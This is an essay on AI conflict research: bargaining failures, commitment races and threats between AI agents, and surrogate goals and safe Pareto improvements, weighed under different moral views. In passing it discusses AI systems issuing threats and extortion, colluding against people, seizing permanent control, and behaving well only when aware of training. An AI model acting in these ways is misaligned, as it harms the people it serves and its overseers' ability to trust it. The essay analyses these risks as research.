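# Which AI conflict research directions survive without suffering-focused premises

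## What is AI conflict research, and why did it begin with concern about suffering?

AI conflict research studies how AI systems acting for different people, companies or states could threaten one another, fight, or collude at someone else's expense, and how to prevent this. It draws on game theory, the study of war in international relations, and machine learning. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out much of the field's early programme. Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation whose main aim is to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. People who mainly worry about harm in the next few years, human extinction, or the loss of a very good future may wonder how much of that programme they have reason to support.

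### Outcomes that every party regrets

Chicken is the standard illustration. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton assigns these payoffs, with driver 1's first in each cell:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose driver 1 expects the other to drive on. Driver 1 then loses 1 by swerving and 10 by driving on, so driver 1 should swerve. If driver 1 expects the other to swerve, driving on gains 1 and swerving gains nothing, so driver 1 should drive on. Two outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If both act on the equilibrium they prefer, they both drive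 on and crash.

In another equilibrium, each driver chooses at random and drives on one time in ten. Swerving and driving on then have the same expected payoff, −0.1. The drivers crash in one game out of a hundred, and on average each does worse than if both always swerved.

No one in this story is stupid or cruel. Two AI systems negotiating for rival states can face payoffs with the same structure, where "drive on" means making a binding threat to do damage unless the other side hands over a disputed resource.

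Bargaining is the attempt to agree on an outcome that all parties prefer to having no agreement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, such as any move away from the crash. A bargaining failure is an outcome in which parties fight or waste resources even though some agreement would have left all of them better off.

War is the example political scientists have studied most. In a made-up example, two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 20, so war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they drew lots for the territory at the same odds, the expected values would be 60 and 40. To explain why rational states might still fight, Clifton starts from three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995: the parties cannot trust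 each other to keep a settlement, they hold private information about their strength and have reason to lie about it, or they cannot divide the prize. Drawing lots solves the problem of an indivisible prize in principle. The other two problems remain, because the loser of the draw may attack anyway, and two countries that each expect to win will not agree on the odds.

In a later overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk added further causes. A system may mistake an innocent act for an attack and punish it. Two systems may have committed themselves to incompatible demands. Or a system may lack the motivation to look for a deal, or even value harm to others for its own sake. This last cause could be a failure of alignment, where alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intends. The other causes can arise even between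 systems that serve their principals faithfully. Stefan Torges (2021) concluded in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that successful alignment does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even very intelligent systems may still fail to find the deal, because the data one agent has may be far from enough to show what the other is like, especially when both have reason to hide what they know. It grants that such systems will often find the deal, since the ability to cooperate is useful for almost any goal, and that some very smart people think intelligence is enough to avoid conflict.

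Stastny and colleagues found a small version of the problem in an experiment the Center describes. They trained agents with an algorithm called LOLA, then paired agents from separate training runs, as though two developers had built them independently. The pairs coped in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with one obvious cooperative outcome. They often failed in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and ended up with lower payoffs than both could have had. These are toy games, so we can't use them to estimate how often advanced systems would fail. But the agents failed because they ranked two good agreements differently, and such disagreements are common outside the laboratory.

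### Commitments and threats

A credible commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future conduct that others can verify. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees it happen.

Commitments can also make cooperation possible. In Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. But if one player commits to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 2, and so cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game to argue that it is worth building machines that can make conditional commitments.

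But the same power also makes threats believable. A threat is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. In Clifton's threat game, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 2 for nothing by following through, so a clear-headed target should expect a bluff and refuse. If the threatener can bind itself beforehand to follow through, giving in becomes the target's best reply. But the target could also bind itself never to give in, and a threatener who learned of this in time would not make the threat. If each side binds itself before learning what the other has done, the result is an executed threat, in which the target loses 10 and the threatener loses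 2.

People do not always reason in this clear-headed way. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments, people typically reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. Clifton notes that AI systems might do the same if humans direct them or if their training gave them humanlike habits.

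Clifton singles out AI because machines may be able to do things in a negotiation that people cannot. They might modify themselves, build successors to specification, or let a counterpart inspect parts of their internal workings. People, by contrast, usually cannot use the law to bind themselves to a threat, for example by publicly asking to be imprisoned if they fail to carry it out. One question he left open is what bargaining would look like without such limits.

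### The path from threats to suffering

The agenda itself makes few moral claims. Its stated target is catastrophic inefficiency in dealings between actors with transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave the motive in a preface posted in December 2019, where it described its purpose as reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

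One early reader of the preface wondered whether ordinary human life, copied onto a great many planets, would already count as astronomical suffering. The Center was reconsidering its definition at the time and settled on a relative measure, under which the suffering must be significant compared with all expected future suffering that people today can influence.

Such an outcome is terrible on almost any moral view. On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, also takes priority over creating good things. Someone who holds this view may care more about a small chance of an s-risk than about a larger chance that humanity dies out painlessly.

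S-risks could arise from malevolence, accidents, or conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk judged conflict to be among the most important, tractable, and neglected of these sources. It singled out threats against altruistic values by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance. The preface contains little argument for this judgement beyond mentioning the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of strategic threats, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct.

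A demand succeeds only if the target considers the threatened harm worse than giving in. In Clifton's numbers, a harm of 10 is enough to extract a concession of 5, but a harm of 4 would not be. So a threatener who wants a large concession has to look for whatever the target minds most and the easiest way to bring it about, and its own preferences hardly matter. If the target cares only about its territory, the threatener will threaten its territory. If the target is an AI system acting for people who regard extreme suffering as the worst thing there is, the most effective threat may be to create suffering, possibly in beings that have no part in the dispute. Even a threatener that is indifferent to suffering, and would never have caused any for its own ends, then has a reason to threaten a great deal of it, because the target wants to prevent it.

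Threats to cause suffering also work on targets who are not suffering-focused, since most people would give up something to prevent torture. These targets are likely to have other concerns that a threatener could exploit. A target that gives in loses resources, which is bad but is not an s-risk. For the threat to lead to an s-risk, someone must be able to cause suffering on that scale, threaten to do so, be refused, and then follow through. The preface does not estimate the probability of any of these steps.

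In a review posted among the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found the path from conflict to suffering plausible but doubted that it should persuade most people to prioritize the agenda. The editor reasoned that an amoral AI would have little use for humans suffering rather than not existing, so conflict and executed threats are the most likely route to widespread deliberate suffering. The agenda therefore makes sense for someone who thinks s-risks are far worse than extinction. Other technical work should do more good in the view of someone who thinks s-risks are worse, but not overwhelmingly so, because an AI that doesn't care about humans is a more likely failure and an easier one to target. Another commenter objected that some of the agenda's questions, such as when people come to believe an AI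 system's commitments, matter on a very wide range of moral views. The editor agreed that the agenda was useful outside s-risks and thought it might matter for strategy research, but still ranked it below other technical work for people who don't consider s-risks overwhelmingly worse than extinction.

Hardly anyone denies that AI conflict would be bad, but as that exchange shows, people disagree about whether preventing it deserves scarce researchers if extreme suffering gets no special weight.

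### Other people arrived by other routes

The preface to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes its questions as beneficial from "a range of both normative views and empirical beliefs", not only to suffering-focused readers. One of the researchers involved added in the comments that he had tried to pick directions that are especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. The Center was looking for collaborators, so it had an obvious interest in saying this. Stronger evidence is that others arrived at much the same problems without starting from suffering-focused views.

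Dafoe and colleagues are the clearest case. Their paper came out in December 2020, but its first draft dates from August 2019, some months before the Center's preface. Its opening example is a self-driving car that wants to cross several lanes. Another car will make room only if the first can commit to moving along and not staying in its lane. Later examples include pandemic preparedness, disarmament and the avoidance of nuclear war, where the stakes are trillions of dollars or millions of lives. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human principal and a machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, among principals whose preferences all count. They thought their own field paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess, in which the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. By a rough count based on keywords, such games received 10 to 15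 per cent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, against 2 per cent in economics. They also warn that better cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when sellers collude on prices, and that skill at cooperating is closely related to skill at coercion.

Six months earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had started from concern about human survival. They focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They reach the topic of conflict through what they call the multiplicity thesis. If one developer learns to delegate safely to one powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, the developer will have reason to sell copies, and rivals will try to replicate it. Soon many parties will be delegating to many systems,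 a situation that research on a single human with a single machine does not cover.

Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of whether people would manage anyway. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, and the generals of the First World War had not adapted to their own weapons. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which pattern AI will follow and conclude only that it is wise to work on the problem in technical detail before the world needs the answers. These analogies support preparation in general better than they support any particular project. Critch and Krueger describe twenty-nine research directions, and only four concern many people delegating to many systems.

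AI conflict has since become a common topic in AI safety. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names conflict and collusion as general safety problems. But the Center on Long-Term Risk has kept its original purpose. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its conceptual research now aims to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The Center's *Research Overview* traces this work to the 2020 agenda.

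The organisation has also been candid about how far its case depends on its values. In the overview of its multi-agent research, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that reducing conflict could be extremely valuable even to someone who gives no weight to suffering, because conflict can threaten humanity's existence or waste much of what a surviving civilisation could have achieved. It then conceded that the work is "more clearly important" for those who put preventing the worst outcomes first. Both statements concern conflict research as a whole, which is too coarse a unit, since the field contains projects with quite different mechanisms and beneficiaries. Five of them matter most here:

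- Surrogate goals are added goals that an AI system would defend as firmly as its principal's real interests, so that threats are aimed at something harmless.
- Prevention of commitment races deals with situations in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do, so that parties bind themselves too early and to incompatible demands.
- Threat-resistant bargaining is the search for policies and procedures that make threats against an AI agent unprofitable without making their execution more likely.
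- Measures against collusion are meant to stop AI agents from cooperating in ways that harm a third party or defeat the purpose of the system they work in.
- Escalation management tries to keep a conflict in which AI systems advise or act from growing more severe step by step.

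## How can one tell whether a research direction depends on a moral premise?

One can test whether a research direction depends on suffering-focused views by asking how much of its value would disappear if suffering had no special weight, and whether the remaining value would still exceed that of other work the same researchers could do. This is a better test than asking whether people without those views would welcome the research, since almost everyone would welcome research that makes AI systems less likely to fight.

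### A sum over kinds of outcome

A research direction does good by changing how likely various outcomes are. For each kind of bad outcome, take the amount by which a year of extra work lowers its probability. Multiply that by a weight, which says how bad a given value system considers the outcome compared with an ordinary future in which humanity survives. The value of the work is the sum of these products:

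value = (r₁ × w₁) + (r₂ × w₂) + (r₃ × w₃) + …

Each r is a reduction in probability and each w is a weight. The r's are matters of fact, though nobody knows them well, and moral views affect only the w's. If the work makes an outcome more likely, the r for that outcome is negative and counts against the work.

In an example with invented numbers, direction A lowers the risk of extinction and the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk) by one in a million each. Direction B costs the same and lowers extinction risk by the same amount, but does not affect s-risk. If extinction has a weight of 1 and an s-risk has a weight of 10, A scores 11 and B scores 1, counting in millionths. Without the s-risk term, both score 1, so the preference for A over B depends entirely on that term.

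Direction A still has some value without the moral premise, but this is a weak result. Suppose another direction, C, costs the same as the others and lowers extinction risk by five in a million.

| | Score if an s-risk weighs 10 | Score if an s-risk weighs 1 | Score without the s-risk term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Direction B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direction C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A beats C only if an s-risk weighs more than four times as much as extinction. Someone who weighs it three times as much should agree that A is worthwhile but still fund C. The Alignment Newsletter's editor took a similar position on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. When researchers are scarce, choosing a direction requires the stronger claim that it beats the best alternative. It would be suspiciously convenient if the work best suited to preventing extreme suffering also came first under every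 other value system.

Removing the s-risk term altogether is only a device for the calculation, since hardly anyone gives astronomical suffering zero weight. If a project lowers the probability of a future full of suffering by one in a million and raises the probability of painless human extinction by the same amount, it scores 9 with a weight of 10 on s-risk and 1 on extinction. Without the s-risk term it scores −1, because preventing the suffering no longer counts in its favor. The middle column of the table is closer to what most people who aren't suffering-focused believe.

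### Value systems that put the downside first

Writers on cause prioritisation, the comparison of different ways of doing good, sort value systems by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused value systems mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused ones mainly recommend bringing about very good futures, with vast numbers of people living well for a very long time. Suffering-focused views are the most prominent downside-focused ones, but views that give the most weight to inequality or violated rights can be downside-focused too.

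The same moral view can be upside-focused or downside-focused, depending on the facts. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally has an upside-focused view if they expect the future to offer far more happiness to create than suffering to prevent, but the same view would be downside-focused if the future looked bleak enough. One proponent of the distinction guesses that, given how the future actually looks, a view becomes downside-focused when it counts preventing extreme suffering as roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. The proponent warns that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so these figures are at most an indication of how much more weight a view must give to preventing suffering.

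A critic objected that the distinction groups together people who agree on very little. Someone who thinks only suffering matters might see no loss in an empty universe, while someone who counts suffering somewhat more than happiness might want humanity to settle space. The proponent replied that the long-term projects these views recommend still fall into two rough clusters. That seems good enough for sorting projects, but it doesn't help much with ranking them, because A and C in the table swap ranks when the weight on suffering passes 4, and a label like "downside-focused" doesn't specify the weight.

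The weight on extinction can also vary, and on some views it is negative. If humanity died out, it could not settle other planets, and suffering on an astronomical scale would probably require that. A strongly downside-focused person may therefore see little value, or even harm, in preventing extinction by nuclear war or an engineered disease. Extinction caused by AI is an exception, because an AI system that displaced humanity might settle space itself and create suffering there. The proponent also argues that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risk, since they have good reason to cooperate with people who hold other values. Still, direction B's score of 1 could fall to zero or below on a strongly downside-focused view. Dropping the suffering-focused premise can therefore make some work on AI conflict more attractive, if its main effect is to help humanity survive.

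### What the other grounds appeal to

Near-term grounds appeal only to harms to people and institutions now or in the next few years. These harms can be enormous. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set aside future generations and ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety.

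Their package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5 in 9. Across 330 million Americans, the package would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

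The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by claiming that, among the many possible worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate, but they have no data for either number. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world sees a pandemic that bad about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Near-term grounds for AI conflict research should likewise be strongest where the harm has already happened.

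By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one in a million is worth $646 million to Americans. A $5 million research programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in a hundred million. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so a sincere advocate of almost any safety project can believe that it passes this cost-benefit test. Passing shows that a direction is worth something, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Shulman and Thornley to suggest that standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks, even for people who are not mainly concerned with the distant future.

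Extinction-focused grounds for research are limited to lowering the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A single disaster can matter on both near-term and extinction-focused grounds, but with very different weights. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that, over the next century, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5 per cent and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential is about 0.1 per cent. On those estimates, every full-scale nuclear war would matter on near-term grounds because it would kill billions of people, but only about one in fifty would also matter on extinction-focused grounds.

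Upside-focused grounds concern how much value a surviving civilisation achieves. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that these grounds deserve about as much attention as survival. He distinguishes two ways to improve the future. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Flourishing means improving the future humanity gets if it avoids them.

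Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill says his own views are close to this. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of that value in expectation (20 per cent × 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent × 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

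*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to a Forethought series, models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F, where S is the probability of survival and F is the expected value given survival. The ratio of 36 between the possible gain from raising F to 100 per cent and the possible gain from raising S to 100 per cent depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 1.9 with S at 65 per cent and F at 50 per cent, and rises to 9,801 with S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent. Someone who expects survivors to build a near-ideal world anyway has little reason to work on F.

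Conflict between AI systems could lower either factor. A war that killed everyone would lower S, while one that left a poorer or crueller civilisation would lower F. A peace in which the most ruthless party had extorted most of the resources might also lower F.

The supplement adds a complication that is particularly relevant to conflict. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F is 10 per cent on average. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is the badly run one, because catastrophes mostly happen there. The expected F then falls to 1.9 per cent, and saving the world is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth. A world that comes close to destruction through war between AI systems is plausibly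 a badly run one, so an upside-focused person should expect less from merely surviving such a war than from making the world less prone to it. Forethought also gives an opposing consideration and calls the matter debatable.

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how much a year of work would shrink either one, which is the r in the sum. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, so he doesn't claim that Flourishing comes first. The supplement gives some reasons for the worry. A single company or country can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas many improvements to F, such as rules for settling space, need agreement among governments. Most people also want to stay alive and can learn to fear a new danger, but few want distant galaxies to be put to better use.

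### Suffering still counts without the premise

A person who gives up the suffering-focused premise still cares about suffering but no longer gives it priority. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally still considers a galaxy full of misery a catastrophe, and a worse one than an empty galaxy. S-risks therefore still count for them, but with less weight.

How much weight an upside-focused person gives to preventing an s-risk depends on the case. A future in which 99 per cent of an astronomical population lives very well and 1 per cent suffers terribly contains an s-risk, because the total suffering is astronomical. An upside-focused person may still think that future is well worth having, and would want to end the suffering without losing the rest. A future with suffering and almost nothing else is bad on any ordinary view.

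MacAskill files s-risks under Flourishing because they concern how good the future is, not whether there is one. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on securing good outcomes is generally more important than work on s-risks. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and cites the many people concerned with them who have come to doubt whether they can tell which actions help.

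Those are mostly claims about facts. A reader who accepts MacAskill's weights could still favour a particular project on AI conflict after seeing good evidence that it substantially lowers an s-risk. A suffering-focused reader who shares his doubts about tractability may have little reason to fund it. Whether a direction depends on a moral premise is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer could change with better evidence about what the work achieves.

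The case for studying threats can survive a change in how heavily bad outcomes are weighed against good ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay in the same series, asks whether groups with different values could all get nearly what they want by trading. If some groups would be content with one galaxy and others want as many as possible, trade could go very well. But a group that cares about animals, for example, is open to extortion by anyone willing to mistreat them. The essay argues that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. This could happen if the right moral view weighs bad things more heavily than good ones, but also if it weighs them equally and terrible things take far fewer resources to create than comparably good things.

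If value has an upper limit, good and bad offset one another, and bad things don't weigh especially heavily, a mostly great future looks likely even with some executed threats. But most of the views the essay considers are sensitive to executed threats, and it recommends trying hard to prevent them even if that requires some sacrifice. Forethought adds that people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion without anyone carrying out a threat. That loss matters on upside-focused grounds and need not involve any suffering. By its own account, the essay does not examine threats in depth, so it is better evidence that upside-focused people have reason to care about the problem than that any particular remedy works.

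The test therefore omits the s-risk term when it uses only near-term or extinction-focused grounds. When it uses upside-focused grounds, it keeps the term at the weight an upside-focused person would give it.

### Conditions that hold under any values

A project that changes no probabilities has zero value, whatever the weights. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when research aimed specifically at conflict changes anything that ordinary alignment work and growing AI capabilities would not change anyway. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Clifton et al. assume that catastrophic conflict would be harmful enough to deserve attention, and look for conditions under which technical work could reduce it.

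One condition is that AGIs would sometimes fight, either because no settlement would leave all of them better off than conflict would, or because they are capable enough to fight a costly war but not capable enough to avoid it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of the same sequence, offers a serious case for optimism. It suggests that AGIs could use their unusual bargaining abilities to keep the peace, for example by letting a counterpart inspect copies of them or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But strategic pressures early in AGI development might still cause conflict, and inspection methods would presumably be least mature then.

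The other condition concerns intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. Clifton and colleagues argue that intent alignment may be neither enough to prevent unwanted conflict nor the only way to prevent it. If it were both, people worried about conflict should simply work on alignment.

They restrict the question to what they call unendorsed conflict, which arises from decisions that none of the human principals would endorse after proper reflection. If a government knowingly orders its AI system to start a war, the problem is the government's motives, and training the system better won't fix them.

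Intent-aligned systems can end up in unendorsed conflict only if a system either lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands what its overseers want, and consulting the overseers also fails to prevent the damage. For example, an AI system negotiating over a shipping lane for a state might be entirely loyal but wrongly believe that its overseers would rather fight than accept a humiliating settlement. The overseers would correct it if it asked, but it can't ask if the other side's ultimatum expires in two seconds. The system could also misunderstand how its overseers would want it to reason about hard bargaining problems, a question they may never have considered themselves.

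One objection to working on AI conflict now is that aligned AI assistants could do the research much faster than people can, so perhaps people should get alignment right and leave the rest to the assistants. Clifton and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend putting off questions that can wait and working now on how to use such assistants to avoid conflict, including how to stop them from locking in bad commitments early on. The objection applies whatever a funder's values are, because it concerns how much difference present work makes.

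Conflict-specific work might also help if alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues imagine developers training two AI security systems side by side and keeping whichever scores higher. Each system gains when the other does badly, so the training may produce a lasting preference for harming counterparts. The developers can remove that pressure by not rewarding the systems competitively, even if they cannot tell what other goals the systems are acquiring. The argument applies only to early training, before a system starts to behave well because it knows it is being trained. Clifton and colleagues grant that it would be difficult to steer a misaligned system's conduct in conflicts more precisely than this.

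They conclude that several research directions deserve some of the effort that goes into preventing existential catastrophes from AI, but they allow that alignment research could be a better use of that effort, even for reducing conflict. They also set aside the possibility that AI systems with better cooperative skills might collude against people. That harm would be a negative r in the sum, and a full assessment has to include it.

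The sequence notes near its start that the case for work on AGI conflict seems stronger for those who prioritise reducing s-risks. The possibility of failed alignment helps to explain why. If a misaligned AI system has already taken permanent control, someone focused on preventing extinction has little left to protect, and an upside-focused person has probably lost most of what there was to gain. A suffering-focused person still has a great deal at stake, because the system might go to war with another and create suffering on an enormous scale. Work that keeps aligned AI systems out of wars their overseers don't want can therefore appeal to all of these people, while work that makes misaligned systems less vicious depends much more on the weight given to outcomes worse than extinction.

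## How do surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements work?

A surrogate goal or a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) reduces what parties lose when a negotiation fails, without any of them lowering its demands. The failure leads to something milder than the war or executed threat they would otherwise have faced. Surrogate goals came first and deal only with threats, while SPIs extend the idea to bargaining in general.

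### Deflecting a threat onto something harmless

In Clifton's threat game, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threatener follows through. Suppose the target is an AI system that negotiates for a company, and the threatened harm is an attack on the company's staff. Before any threat arrives, the company gives the system an extra goal of preventing something nobody minds. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) suggested the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The system now treats the creation of such a sphere as a loss of 10, the same as the attack.

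The threatener can now choose what to threaten. In this example, making the sphere costs slightly less than carrying out the attack.

| | Attack on staff | Platinum sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain if the system gives in | 5 | 5 |
| Threatener's cost of following through | 2 | 1.9 |
| Harm done, by the system's own goals | 10 | 10 |
| Harm done to the company | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the system gives in to nine out of ten threats of either kind. The threatener's expected value is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3 from threatening an attack and 4.31 from threatening to make the sphere, so a threatener who cares only about payoffs will threaten to make the sphere. The company's expected loss falls from 5.5 to 4.5, because the one threat in ten that is carried out now produces a metal sphere and hurts nobody.

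The remaining loss of 4.5 comes from giving in. A surrogate goal only removes the damage from executed threats. As Baumann acknowledged, it doesn't protect the company's resources from extortion or stop the extortionist from growing richer.

The calculation depends on the system giving in equally often to both kinds of threat. If it resisted threats about the sphere more firmly, the threatener would go back to threatening the staff. If it gave in to them more readily, extortion would be more profitable and the company would face more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on SPIs calls this requirement "concession equivalence". For any given demand, the target must be as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that costs the threatener r times as much to carry out. Here r is 2 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.05. A ratio slightly above 1 rewards the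 threatener for switching, and a larger one can compensate a threatener who isn't quite sure the target will respond as promised.

Under this definition, a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if they were threats of attack is enough, even if the system has no new desire. A surrogate goal is one way to produce that policy, and the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether outsiders could verify a changed goal more easily than a promise about future conduct.

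### What can go wrong with the sphere

A threatener acts on what it believes the target cares about. If it thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, it will threaten the staff, and the company will be neither better nor worse off than before. Convincing the threatener is difficult because a system that truly fears platinum spheres has good reason to hide that fear. Baumann therefore recommended announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. He also thought advanced AI might make this easier if a threatener could check the target's goals by running a faithful simulation of it.

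The surrogate goal must also not interfere with the system's other work when nobody is making threats. A sphere of that exact size almost never occurs by chance, so the goal would rarely interfere. A more elegant version would apply only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat, but the system would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is hard. Baumann's 2018 *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that this requirement is in tension with credibility, because a goal that never affects everyday conduct gives outsiders little chance to see that the system really has it.

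The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original interests. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both at once. Even with an unrelated goal, a threatener who wants more leverage might threaten the sphere and the staff together. Baumann suggested making the loss grow with the size of the sphere, so that the threatener could raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

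Changes in the price of platinum can also cause problems. If the spheres become cheap to make, extortion becomes more attractive, and if they become expensive, threateners go back to threatening the target's original interests. Baumann wanted adopting a surrogate goal to be neutral for threateners. If it hurt them, they might punish the target, and the punishment would fall on its original interests, because those are what it cares about when deciding whether to adopt the goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he later pointed out that the parties usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. The threatener may know what each threat would take to carry out, while the target has to guess. A target that wants to be sure of deflecting threats must then make the surrogate threat clearly more attractive, which weakens its bargaining position.

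Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who had independently considered a similar idea, objected that such an agent would change its goals again. Once it cares about spheres, it has the same reason to protect them as it had to protect the staff, so it could adopt a second surrogate goal or delete the first. Baumann replied that the agent could also value keeping its present goals, though he wasn't sure how to implement this without blocking other changes that might be needed. A reader of his essay proposed choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, which would give the agent an ordinary reason to keep caring about it.

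### From one trick to a general definition

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's 2017 essay was the first published account and named the idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021, journal version 2022). They asked how people who delegate a negotiation can improve on the result without predicting it.

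In the main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both send armies to claim it, they fight, and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country without an army loses badly to a country with one, so both commissions will raise an army whether or not they demand the desert.

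The two parliaments can do better by jointly changing their instructions. They forbid both commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions face the same choice with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the result is a diplomatic dispute that is actually worth 1 to each country. The pretend −3 has the same function as the platinum sphere. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would be vulnerable.

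Sometimes one party can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots with different owners that share a resource. Robot 1 always gains by stealing from the shared supply, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can prevent it from stealing and have it value each honest outcome as it would have valued the corresponding outcome with theft and guarding. Robot 2 then no longer needs to guard the supply, the robots settle their other disagreements as they would have anyway, and both owners gain.

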